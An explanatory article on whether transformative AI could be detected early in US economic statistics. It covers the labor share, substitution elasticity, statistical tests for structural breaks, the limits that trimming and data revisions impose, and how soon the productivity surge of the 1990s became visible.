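# Detecting Transformative AI in Economic Data: Structural Breaks as Early Warning

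## How AI could separate output from labor, and where it would show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its arrival should show up in government statistics on output, hours, pay and interest rates. Several relationships among these statistics have held roughly steady for generations in economies where production needs people. Economists have therefore asked whether a structural break, meaning a lasting change in one of these series, could give early warning that production was starting to need people less. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, so the conclusions may not apply to other countries.

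In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many readers took this to mean something much smaller. Muehlhauser responded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* with a chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The chart shows a far larger change after the Industrial Revolution than from the Black Death or the two world wars.

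That definition specifies the size of the change but not its mechanism. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) propose that AI is transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. At present, extra machines are of limited use without workers to run them, and sustained growth has depended on technology that raises what each worker can do, at about 2 percent a year in the developed world. Suppose instead that machines could do all the work, including building more machines. In the simplest version, output becomes Y = AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, B is the productivity of a worker and A is, in effect, the number of machines a machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate and the workforce does not, output grows with K, and labor's share of output, BL/(AK + BL), falls toward zero.

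Output decouples from labor when it keeps growing while hours worked and labor income matter less and less to it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the limiting case, in which computing power can perform all economically valuable work, growth follows the supply of computing power, and labor's share of GDP converges to zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on that paper, use the word "decouple" for this result. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which owners can accumulate like equipment. Near full automation in their model, total labor income can shrink because fewer jobs still need a human, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Data on the wages of employed people alone would not show that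 decline.

The economist Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957 that output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and that labor receives a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek argue that transformative AI would break both patterns.

### The basic series and the identity that ties them together

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the growth of output that growth in labor and capital does not explain; it is a residual, and economists read it, with some caution, as technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity Measures*, the handbook of the agency that compiles the American figures, links the two:

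growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

If total factor productivity (TFP) grows 0.8 percent, capital per hour grows 3 percent, the capital share is 40 percent and the workforce's skills don't change, labor productivity grows 2 percent. Additional capital contributes 1.2 percentage points of that growth (40 percent of 3). A boom in data-center construction could therefore raise labor productivity for a while without any gain in TFP.

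The labor share is the fraction of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The Bureau calculates it as compensation divided by output, both in current dollars, and publishes the remainder as the nonlabor share. The capital share is the nonlabor share minus taxes on production, net of subsidies.

A little algebra connects the labor share to productivity. Write W for hourly compensation in dollars, H for hours worked, Y for real output and P for the price of output. Then

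labor share = (W × H) / (P × Y) = (W / P) / (Y / H)

The labor share equals real hourly compensation divided by output per hour, if both are deflated by the same price index. It therefore falls whenever productivity grows faster than real pay. If an hour of work yields $100 of output and earns the worker $60, the labor share is 60 percent. If productivity then grows 3 percent a year and real pay grows 2 percent, after ten years the hour yields about $134 and earns about $73, and the labor share is 54.4 percent. The share has fallen even though the worker's real pay has risen every year, by 22 percent in total.

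The proviso about prices matters in practice because the Bureau deflates pay by consumer prices and output by a different index, so its published series for productivity and real pay can diverge even when the labor share doesn't change.

The wage equals output per worker times the labor share by definition, so any two of these quantities determine the third. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) can therefore treat only two of them as free. This also means that a falling labor share and pay that lags behind productivity are one warning sign rather than two, apart from differences in prices and measurement.

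### How fast the labor share would move

The identity is bookkeeping, and it leaves open how quickly AI would shift income from labor to capital. A good deal turns on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how readily capital replaces labor when their relative cost changes. The usual way to put it into a model is a production function in which s is constant:

Y = [a(AK)^r + (1 − a)(BL)^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

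Here a is a fixed weight on capital, and A and B convert machines and workers into effective units, so that a chip that does twice the work counts as two. If competition gives each input its marginal product, capital earns a(AK)^r × Y^(1 − r) and labor earns (1 − a)(BL)^r × Y^(1 − r). Divide one by the other and output cancels:

capital income / labor income = [a/(1 − a)] × k^((s − 1)/s), where k = AK/BL

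The term k is effective capital per effective worker. When s is 1, the exponent is zero and the income shares stay constant however much capital accumulates. This is the Cobb-Douglas function used in older growth models. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that these models ruled out by construction any technology that benefits capital at labor's expense.

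Suppose the capital share starts at 40 percent and effective capital per worker, k, grows 10 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards. After ten years k has multiplied by 2.59. With s at 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio of capital to labor income rises from 0.67 to 0.81 and the capital share reaches about 45 percent. With s at 2 the capital share reaches about 52 percent. With s at 1 it stays at 40 percent, and with s at 0.8 it falls to about 34 percent, because capital has become abundant and labor is the bottleneck. Even rapid technical change can therefore look like slow drift in the labor share, which falls by less than half a point a year when s is 1.25.

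An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1 is a threshold for growth as well as for income shares. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that long-run growth requires technology that keeps making workers more productive if the elasticity is below 1, while capital accumulation can sustain growth by itself if it is above 1. Trammell and Korinek take the evidence to show that the elasticity today is no higher than 1. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) observes that the published estimates concern traditional capital, and nobody has a long record of firms choosing between workers and AI.

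A falling labor share is also not enough to determine s. The formula gives the same fall if s is above 1 and k is rising, or if s is below 1 and k is falling because workers' effectiveness has grown faster than the capital stock. Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*, describe both explanations for the decline in the American labor share. Some economists attribute it to firms replacing workers with cheaper computers, while Robert Lawrence argues that capital and labor are complements and that effective capital per worker has been shrinking.

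In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), an expansion of AI lowers the labor share whenever the elasticity between labor and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the total, as in the example of the $100 hour. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that decoupling has not begun.

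The analysis so far treats the weight a as fixed, which may be wrong for AI. Korinek and colleagues, in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (an arm of the AI developer Anthropic), instead model the economy as a set of tasks, some of which AI takes over and others of which it helps people do. The labor share falls even though the elasticity across tasks is only 0.5, because when AI automates a task, the whole wage bill for that task moves to capital, however small the cost saving that prompted the switch.

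In their middle scenario, AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work by 2030, weighted by what that work earned, and automates three quarters of it. One new human task appears for every four that disappear, so labor loses a net 0.75 × 0.75 × 12 = 6.75 percent of its tasks. The remaining human tasks become bottlenecks and attract more spending, which raises the labor share by about 2 percent. Capital becomes scarcer and more expensive, which lowers it by about 1.5 percent. Overall, the labor share falls by a little over 6 percent, from 60 percent to about 56 percent.

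The paper compares three such scenarios with an economy without AI. The scenarios show which US data series would move and by how much, but the paper doesn't assign probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs, % | 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
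| TFP growth, % a year | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labor share, % of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Average wage, % above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Employment in cognitive jobs, % change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Net return to capital, % a year | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

In the extreme column, output decouples almost completely from labor income. GDP is 32 percent above its no-AI path and total labor income is half a percent above, so practically all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The modest column would be very hard to distinguish from no AI. In the substantial column, the labor share falls about four points in four years, only slightly less than it fell in the four decades after 1980.

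The labor share could also fail as a signal in the other direction, by staying constant while growth is rapid. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where this happens because machines replace people in making machines, while consumer goods still come from a Cobb-Douglas mix of capital and labor. They reasonably set this aside as an edge case, but it is a reason not to rely on one series alone.

### Breaks, cycles, trends and outliers

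A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters that generate a series, such as its average growth rate. If output per hour grows about 1.5 percent a year for two decades and about 3 percent for the next two, the series has a break near the middle. Each long stretch of steady average behavior is called a regime.

Most movements in economic data are not structural breaks. A trend is steady movement with unchanged parameters. For example, output per hour that grows 2 percent every year doubles in thirty-five years without a break. An outlier is a single unusual reading, such as one from a quarter when a hurricane shuts refineries, after which the series returns to where it was.

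The labor share has a cycle, meaning a swing that reverses or levels off as the economy moves between recession and expansion. Giandrea and Sprague found that, across six American recessions, the share fell by an average of about 1.3 points in the three quarters after the trough, because output recovers before employers feel any pressure to raise pay. It then roughly leveled out. In the example above with s at 1.25, AI would take almost three years to move the share as far as an ordinary recovery does in nine months.

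Slow drift is hard to classify. If the labor share starts to fall by half a percentage point a year, its trend has broken, but for the first few years the decline is well within the range of the business cycle. Formal statistical tests can help decide whether such a change is more than chance, but they need data from after the break as well as before it.

### What an early warning has to do

A useful warning must come soon, must rarely be false, and must point to the right cause.

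Speed matters because the window for early warning may be short. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, and by the start of 2030 GDP is growing at 15 percent a year on the most extreme path. A test that needed five years of new data would detect the break on that path too late to be useful. The detection lag is the time between a break and when a test can report it with stated confidence. Publication delays add to this lag. The Bureau's quarterly productivity figures appear within weeks, but the annual labor share series in its TFP accounts appears about 16 months after the end of the year it covers, according to Giandrea and Sprague.

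A false alarm is a reported break where no lasting change occurred. Early figures make false alarms more likely because they are noisy and the agencies later revise them. For example, the first estimate of American productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6 percent, although the rise over the full year was much smaller, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In December the Bureau raised the quarterly figure to 4.9 percent, as Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reported. That revision of 1.3 points is about three times what AI adds to annual GDP growth by 2030 in the modest scenario. It therefore matters whether a claimed detection rests on real-time estimates, which use only the data published by the date in question, or on retrospective ones, which also use later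 data and revisions and may show a break that could not be seen at the time.

Acting on the first high reading gives the earliest warning, but that reading may be noise. Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise but delays the warning.

More data of the same sort will not meet the third demand, because a break can be real and have nothing to do with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes* list technology, capital investment, the level of output, the use of capacity, the organization of production, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce among the influences on labor productivity. A test on the productivity series alone can show, at best, that average growth has changed. Attributing the change to AI requires evidence from outside that series, for instance that the shift is largest in the industries and occupations where firms use AI most, or that its timing doesn't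 fit other explanations.

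## How tests for structural breaks work

A test for a structural break compares two models of the same data, one with a single set of parameters for the whole period and one whose parameters change at some date. The simplest test needs that date in advance. Later tests search for the date, allow for several breaks, or check each new figure as it comes out, but each extension makes a real change harder to detect.

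### A break at a known date

Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. Suppose a researcher suspects that average productivity growth changed in a particular quarter. The researcher fits a single average to all n quarters and adds up the squared errors, S. Then the researcher fits separate averages before and after the suspected date, with squared errors S0 and S1. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, even if nothing changed, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

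F = [(S − S0 − S1)/k] / [(S0 + S1)/(n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of parameters that may change, which is 1 when testing for a change in an average. Without a break, F averages about 1 and exceeds 3.9 in only 5 percent of samples, which is the false alarm rate for a researcher who announces a break only when F is above 3.9.

This version assumes that the series is equally volatile before and after the date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lectures on forecasting, recommends the Wald statistic instead, which drops that assumption. For a change in an average it is

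W = (m1 − m0)² / (s0²/n0 + s1²/n1)

where m0 and m1 are the two averages, s0 and s1 the standard deviations, and n0 and n1 the numbers of quarters. Take the earlier example of two decades at 1.5 percent and two at 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each. Then W = 2.25/(9/80 + 9/80) = 10, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. If only three years have passed since the change, W = 2.25/(9/80 + 9/12) = 2.6, and the same break is not significant. Almost all of the uncertainty in the second calculation comes from the twelve new quarters. Another century of old data would barely help.

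### Searching for the date

Economists seldom know the date of a break beforehand. Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and keeping the largest value, which econometricians call sup-F or sup-Wald. Because this is the largest of many values, the threshold for a known date, 3.84, is too low. A researcher who used it while searching the middle 70 percent of a series with no break would wrongly find one about a third of the time.

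*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the correct thresholds. The standard theory fails because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there was a break. When testing one parameter, the 5 percent threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.85. The example with two decades on each side still exceeds the threshold, but by much less.

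Andrews's thresholds are exact only in very large samples. Hansen's lectures include a test of a seven-parameter forecasting equation for American GDP on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The sup-Wald statistic is 27. Under Andrews's theory, its p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if nothing changed, is 0.008. When Hansen recalculated the p-value using simulated data without a break, a method called the bootstrap, it rose to 0.106 and the apparent break was no longer significant.

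The natural estimate of the break date is the one that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. In Hansen's GDP equation that is the fourth quarter of 1980, but the sum is nearly as small for many other dates. One standard method gives a 90 percent confidence interval from 1979 to 1982. A more cautious method gives 1981 to 2011, which excludes the estimate. The break in the volatility of GDP growth is much clearer. The variance of growth fell by about two thirds around 1983, and the bootstrap confirms that break.

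Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Trying every pair of dates for two breaks, or every triple for three, soon becomes too much to compute. Their algorithm avoids this by calculating the squared errors for each possible segment once and then finding the best combination of segments. A researcher can also find the best single date, split the series there, test each part for another break, and stop when no part shows a significant one. More breaks always improve the fit, so the researcher needs either a test or a penalty to decide how many to keep.

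Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied these methods to American labor productivity in durable goods manufacturing, measured as the monthly growth of industrial production relative to weekly hours from 1947 to early 2001. Hansen modeled each month's growth as a constant plus a fraction of the previous month's growth and tested whether both parameters had stayed the same. The sup statistic was 20.2, with a p-value of 0.0016. Across the series Hansen examined, the estimated date of the change was around 1994 or 1997.

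Hansen searched to within 5 percent of the end of the data, closer than Andrews's usual limit. Simon van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, checked whether this mattered by simulating 10,000 series with no break. A test that should have given false alarms 1 percent of the time gave them 2.3 percent of the time. The corrected p-value for Hansen's break is 0.0097, which is six times the published figure but still strong evidence of a break.

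The number and dates of the breaks are less certain. *US Labor Productivity*, a documentation page for the statistical software package strucchange, applies the Bai-Perron method to the same series. The best single date is December 1981, and the best pair is July 1965 and April 1991. The reported Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters, is very slightly better with no break. Part of the disagreement arises because the package by default requires each regime to contain at least 15 percent of the data, here about eight years, so it could not have placed a break later than early 1993.

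### Why the most recent years drop out

Andrews suggested trimming, which means leaving out the first and last 15 percent of the sample as possible break dates, and most applied work does so. Close to either end, the average before or after the break is calculated from only a few observations, so a single unusual quarter can produce a very large test statistic. Without trimming, the largest statistic across all possible break dates would keep growing as the sample got longer, and no fixed threshold would keep the false alarm rate at 5 percent.

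A standard sup-Wald test can't report a break in the last 15 percent of a series, which severely limits its use for early warning. Quarterly American productivity figures go back to 1947, which gives about 318 growth rates through the third quarter of 2026. Fifteen percent of these is 48 quarters, so a test on the full series can't report a break later than about the third quarter of 2014, eight years before the release of ChatGPT.

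Starting the series later shortens the trimmed period but doesn't solve the problem. In van Norden's simulations with ten years of monthly data, a nominal 5 percent test gave false alarms about 9 percent of the time, even with 20 percent trimmed from each end. The thresholds depend on having enough observations after the break, and starting later doesn't add any. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* derives a rescaled statistic that can cover every date, but for a break two quarters ago, there are still only two quarters of post-break data.

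Tests for a break near the end of a sample can also mislead in practice. In *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?*, Filardo (1995) reported that standard tests dated the start of a steeper American productivity trend to the fourth quarter of 1990, less than five years before the data ended. The paper's more reliable tests, which used simulated thresholds, found no significant break.

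### Tests for the newest data

Chow also proposed a version of his test for a final period too short to estimate the model separately. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, describes it as the Chow forecast test. It fits the model to the earlier data, predicts the latest observations, and checks whether the prediction errors are unusually large. Its threshold is reliable only if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Andrews, in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, removes most of these restrictions and allows a final period as short as one observation.

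In outline, Andrews's method compares the latest stretch with every earlier stretch of the same length. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the last four quarters are abnormal and has data for the 200 quarters before them. The researcher measures the size of the errors in the last four quarters and in each of the 197 earlier runs of four consecutive quarters. If only five of those runs have errors at least as large, the p-value is about 0.025. Because the threshold comes from past errors, the errors need not follow a normal distribution.

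The test is less reliable when volatility changes. If the series has become more volatile, the latest errors will be large even when the average hasn't changed, causing a false alarm. If it has become less volatile, the test may miss a real break. Canadian productivity growth became about half as volatile in the 1980s, so van Norden had to rescale the data before using the test.

Van Norden then applied it to each quarterly edition of the Canadian figures from 1990 to 2009, as Statistics Canada first published them. Most of the significant results came from data published around recessions, and many disappeared within a year. Evidence of a break in 1999 lasted until Statistics Canada revised GDP in May 2002, and then vanished. More often, revisions created strong evidence of a break that nobody could have found in the original figures. A real-time test is therefore subject to errors in the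 data as well as statistical error.

Another approach, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, keeps a running total of prediction errors. It dates from a 1975 paper by Brown, Durbin and Evans. The researcher predicts each observation from the earlier ones, divides the prediction error by its standard deviation, and adds the result to the total. If nothing has changed, positive and negative errors roughly cancel and the total wanders around zero. If average growth rises by 1.5 percentage points and the standard deviation is 3, the total gains about 0.5 a quarter. After eight quarters it has gained about 4, which is weak evidence of a break because the total has a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.8 from chance alone. After 32 quarters the gain is about 16 and the standard deviation is only 5.7, so the evidence is stronger.

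Analysts who want a warning will check the running total, or rerun some other test, every quarter. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) proved in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an ordinary test repeated each time new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually signal a break that never happened. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The swings in a running total of random errors grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of observations, so the total eventually crosses any threshold that grows only at that rate. A 5 percent test repeated on accumulating data has about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm after ten looks, and about 25 percent after twenty.

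Chu and colleagues address this with a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the chance of crossing it when there is no break at 5 percent over the whole monitoring period. They give one procedure based on the CUSUM and one based on fluctuations in the estimated parameters. How soon either detects a break depends on the size of the change, the noise in the series and when the break comes. A late break takes longer to detect because the boundary has already widened and the new errors have to outweigh years of ordinary errors from before the break.

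An example on the strucchange page uses Hansen's manufacturing data from 1964 to 1979 as the baseline and monitors for a break from January 1980. The alarm comes in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with another. If the break came in 1994, detection took at least four years.

### How many quarters a test needs

A simple formula gives the minimum delay. Suppose average growth rises by d points a year, quarterly growth at annual rates has a standard deviation of σ, and n new quarters have arrived. The average of those quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. At the 5 percent level, the researcher announces a break if the new average is more than 1.96 standard errors from the old one. To succeed 80 percent of the time, the true rise has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. So d must equal 2.8 × σ/√n, which gives

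n = (2.8 × σ/d)²

The 80 percent is the test's power, the probability of detecting a break that occurred. With σ = 3, detecting a rise of 1.5 points takes (2.8 × 3/1.5)² = 31.4 quarters, which rounds up to 32, or eight years. Detecting a rise of 8 points takes 1.1 quarters, which rounds up to two, though one quarter would be enough about three times out of four.

The assumed volatility of 3 points is somewhat pessimistic for calm periods. Outside the pandemic years, four-quarter growth in American productivity has recently had a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.3 points. If quarters are independent, the standard deviation of quarterly growth should be twice that, or 2 to 2.6 points. Including 2020 and 2021 would raise this estimate.

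| Rise in average growth, points a year | Quarters needed if σ = 2.3 | Quarters needed if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 166 | 283 |
| 1.0 | 42 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 32 |
| 3.0 | 5 | 8 |
| 8.0 | 1 | 2 |

Halving the size of a break quadruples the time needed to detect it. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds 0.4 points to GDP growth by 2030. If productivity growth rose by that amount and stayed there, a test would need 441 quarters (110 years) of data, assuming σ = 3. In their substantial scenario, the gain is 3.4 points and the test would need seven quarters. But growth builds up gradually in these scenarios, so the count would start later than AI's first effects.

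The formula makes assumptions that shorten the estimated wait. It assumes that the researcher knows the date of the break. If the date is unknown, Andrews's threshold of 8.85 applies and the wait rises from 32 quarters to roughly 58, and the break still has to fall outside the trimmed years. The formula also assumes that quarters are independent. If each quarter's growth has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous quarter's, the wait is about 50% longer.

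The third assumption, that the old average is known precisely, can lead to a large underestimate of the wait when analysts compare the AI years with a short, carefully chosen baseline. With m quarters of earlier data, the uncertainty in the old average adds to that in the new one, and the requirement becomes 1/n = (d/(2.8 × σ))² − 1/m. For a 1.5-point rise and σ = 3, twenty years of earlier data raise the wait from 32 quarters to 52, and ten years raise it to 146. With less than about eight years, no amount of new data would give 80 percent power.

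Even so, the formula's results are close to those of a full simulation. Van Norden simulated Canadian productivity growth with an average of 1.4 percent and ran Andrews's end-of-sample test on it, giving the test the correct break date. The test needed about six quarters to have an even chance of detecting a doubling of growth, and about five years if growth rose by half. For an even chance, the multiplier is 1.96 instead of 2.8, and with the Canadian standard deviation of 1.7 points the formula gives six quarters and just under six years.

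Some models may detect breaks faster because they rely on more assumptions. Regime-switching models, for example, assume that growth moves back and forth between a fast and a slow state.

### Random walks and explosive growth

These tests work best for a series that fluctuates around a stable average or trend. Some series may instead follow a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random shock, so the effect of each shock is permanent. A random walk can drift upward for ten years and then downward for ten years without any change in its parameters.

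In 1989 Perron showed how easily a trend with a break can be mistaken for a random walk. If a series always returns quickly to its trend, but the trend itself shifts once, the standard test for a random walk still fits one straight line through the whole period. The series then stays above or below that line for decades, as it would if shocks never faded, so the test tends to favor a random walk. When the test allowed for a break at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, most of the long American series Perron studied no longer looked like random walks. Critics objected that Perron had chosen those dates with hindsight, and later tests that estimated the date gave weaker evidence against random walks. Hansen (2001) counts tests that separate random walks from broken trends among the three main advances in the field, and Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*,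 review the literature on estimating and testing for breaks.

Tests can also mistake a random walk for a series with a break, which matters more for early warning than the opposite mistake. An ordinary sup-Wald test on the level of a random walk will report breaks far too often, because long swings look like changes in the average. Productivity growth is fairly safe from this problem, since it is already a rate of change. The labor share and interest rates are levels that can wander for years, so a significant break in either deserves more suspicion.

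If AI makes growth accelerate continually, a single shift from one average to another is also the wrong model. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for explosive behavior, mainly to find bubbles in asset prices. It starts from the equation

change in y = a + b × (previous y) + error

A random walk has b = 0. If b is negative, y tends to return to its average, and if b is positive, each increase makes the next one larger. The researcher estimates b over many windows that all end in the current quarter but start at different dates, keeps the largest test statistic, and compares it with a threshold from simulated random walks. The first quarter in which the statistic exceeds the threshold marks the start of the episode. This test doesn't trim the latest data, but even its shortest window must contain several years.

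The test's result depends heavily on the units. Output in dollars has a positive b whenever it grows by a steady percentage, so ordinary 2 percent growth would count as explosive. In logarithms, steady growth is a straight line, and only a rising growth rate is explosive. A jump from 2 percent to a constant 15 percent would then be a break in trend, while a climb from 2 to 15 percent over four years could register as explosive. Applied to the share prices of AI companies, the test can show when price increases began to drive further increases, but that does not establish that AI has changed production.

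### A break in IT investment, and a date picked from the data

Ziółko, Niedziałkowski and Szyma (2026), in *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle*, used the sup-Wald test to look for effects of digital investment on the business cycle. They examined the correlation between quarterly growth in US GDP and in investment in information-processing equipment from 1995 to 2025. The largest statistic, 9.69, falls in the third quarter of 2014, and the correlation drops from +0.45 before that date to −0.12 after it. They call this change "Strategic Decoupling", but it has no direct bearing on whether output still needs labor. The break also comes more than six years before 2021, when their AI era begins.

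The statistic is slightly above the 5 percent threshold of 8.85. No bootstrap was run, and Hansen's GDP example shows that a bootstrap can overturn a stronger result than this one.

Ziółko and colleagues also ran a second test, which compares the correlations before and after the 2014 date as though they had chosen it in advance. It gives a z-score of 3.11 and a p-value of 0.002, or 0.006 after a correction for testing three pairs of series. Both tests measure the same gap, since 3.11 squared is 9.67, which matches the sup-Wald statistic apart from rounding. Only the thresholds differ. The p-value of 0.002 would be right if someone had named the third quarter of 2014 before seeing the data, but that quarter was selected in the search because the gap was widest there. Under Andrews's thresholds, which allow for the search, the p-value lies between 0.01 and 0.05. Ziółko and colleagues acknowledge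 this and advise against treating the second test as independent evidence.

A date taken from outside the data doesn't have this problem. Between 2009–2019 and 2021–2025, periods chosen from the history of technology, the correlation went from +0.33 to −0.25, with a p-value of 0.041. This was one of four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.164. The evidence for a change at the start of the AI era is therefore weak.

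This result does not rule out a change during the AI era. The test used 122 quarters of data but excluded the first and last 15 percent as possible break dates, so the search stopped in about the first quarter of 2021. Nearly all of the AI era fell after that cutoff. Even if a larger break had occurred in 2023, the test could not have assigned it that date.

For Ireland, where data centers are a large part of the economy, the authors tested the correlation between GDP growth and growth in data centers' electricity use. The most likely break date is the first quarter of 2021, the same quarter they had chosen as the start of the AI era, and the correlation rises from −0.14 before the break to +0.41 after it. The matching dates don't confirm a break, because the test statistic is only 2.68, far below the threshold, and some date will always have the highest statistic. A real change remains possible,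 since the test had little power with only 39 quarters of data, 16 of them after the supposed break. The later correlation also depends on the measure of output. When the authors replaced GDP with gross national product, which leaves out the profits that foreign companies earn in Ireland, it fell from 0.41 to 0.01.

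## Productivity growth in the 1990s and the 2020s

American productivity growth is a good test of early warning because it has changed pace three times since 1947, and economists can often go back to the figures that were public at the time. *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Cline, Kahn and Rich, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, January 2025) reports that growth averaged 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972, 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996, 2.9 percent for about the next ten years, and 1.6 percent for the fifteen years to 2022. Growth has since picked up again, while companies have spent heavily on AI.

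### Estimating the probability of a regime

A regime-switching model takes it for granted that average growth changes from time to time. James Hamilton introduced this kind of model in the late 1980s. It assumes that the economy moves back and forth between a few recurring states, and it estimates the probability of each state in each quarter. The simplest version for productivity has two:

growth = m1 + noise in the high-growth regime, and m0 + noise in the low-growth regime

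Nobody observes the regime directly. The model also contains two transition probabilities. A high-growth regime continues into the next quarter with probability p, and a low-growth regime does so with probability q. Three switches in about 310 quarters suggest that the chance of leaving a regime is around 1 percent a quarter, and therefore that a regime lasts 25 years on average.

Let h be last quarter's probability of the high-growth regime. Before the new figure arrives, the possibility of a switch changes it slightly:

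h* = p × h + (1 − q) × (1 − h)

Then the statistical agency publishes growth of y percent. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, h*/(1 − h*), by

exp[(m1 − m0) × (y − (m0 + m1)/2) / σ²]

Growth above the midpoint of the two averages raises the odds of the high-growth regime, and growth below it lowers them. The Cleveland Fed estimates the averages at 1.3 and 3.0 percent. With those averages, a σ of 3 points and a starting probability of 20 percent, a quarter with growth of 3.6 percent raises the probability to about 25 percent. If the agency then revises that quarter's growth to 4.9 percent, the probability becomes 30 percent.

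A single quarter is therefore weak evidence. When growth averages 3.0 percent, the probability takes about 37 quarters to rise from 5 percent to 95 percent, ignoring the chance of further switches. The wait depends heavily on volatility, which has fallen. The standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth was about 4.2 points from 1948 to 1973, which would imply a wait of about 72 quarters, and 2.5 points from 1996 to 2002, which would imply about 25 quarters.

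The model would detect a much larger acceleration sooner. If growth jumped to 8 percent, each quarter of data would roughly triple the odds of the high-growth regime, raising its probability from 20 percent to about 95 percent within a year. But the model has no third state for unprecedented growth, so it would classify the period in the same regime as the 1950s and the late 1990s.

### Adding pay and consumption

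Economists can detect a change in productivity's trend sooner if their model includes other series that share the trend but not all of the noise. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, added real hourly pay and real consumption per hour worked. In the standard growth model, total pay and consumption are each a constant share of output in the long run, so both series grow at the same rate as productivity. Consumption helps identify the trend because people spend more when they expect higher incomes to last.

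Each series in their model has three parts:

series = a × (shared trend) + b × (shared business cycle) + noise of its own

The growth rate of the shared trend switches between high and low. Kahn and Rich give the coefficient a the same value for productivity, pay and consumption, as the theory requires. For a fourth series, hours worked with its own trend removed, a is zero, so the series serves only to identify the business cycle. The cycle has regimes too, because the economy often falls sharply below trend in a recession and then recovers.

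With only productivity and hours data, the probability of the high-growth regime was still about 0.5 in mid-2002, some six years after growth had accelerated. Adding pay and consumption raised it to 0.97, and adding either one alone produced most of that increase.

If the three trending series were equally noisy and their errors were independent, each quarter would provide three times as much evidence, and the wait of 37 quarters would fall to about 12. The true gain is harder to calculate because the series share some errors. A mistake in the count of hours, for example, distorts all three. Adding another series does not always help. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), Kahn and Rich added stock prices, which should respond to good news faster than output does, but the estimates became more erratic, even with hindsight.

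The method assumes that pay and productivity share a trend, which requires a constant labor share, and AI would break that relationship. If AI raised productivity growth to 3 percent while real pay kept growing at 1.3 percent, the pay series would count as evidence for the low-growth regime. The model could then be slowest to detect an acceleration caused by transformative AI.

### How early the 1990s surge was visible

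With hindsight, the model dates the start of the high-growth regime to 1997, slightly later than most of Hansen's estimates for durable goods manufacturing. With data only through the end of 1998, the probability of the high-growth regime was 0.69. It passed 0.9 with data through the first quarter of 1999, and 0.95 with data through the end of that year.

These estimates from 2003 used revised data and parameters estimated from the full period through 2002, neither of which was available in the 1990s. In 2006 Kahn and Rich repeated the exercise with the figures as they stood each August. The probability had risen noticeably by August 1998, and by August 1999 it was almost the same as the retrospective estimate, so the detection lag was about two years.

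That would have been early by the standards of the time. Robert Gordon, a leading sceptic, attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, and other economists doubted the data. According to Kahn and Rich, it was only during the recession of 2001, when productivity growth stayed fairly strong, that most economists accepted that the faster growth would last.

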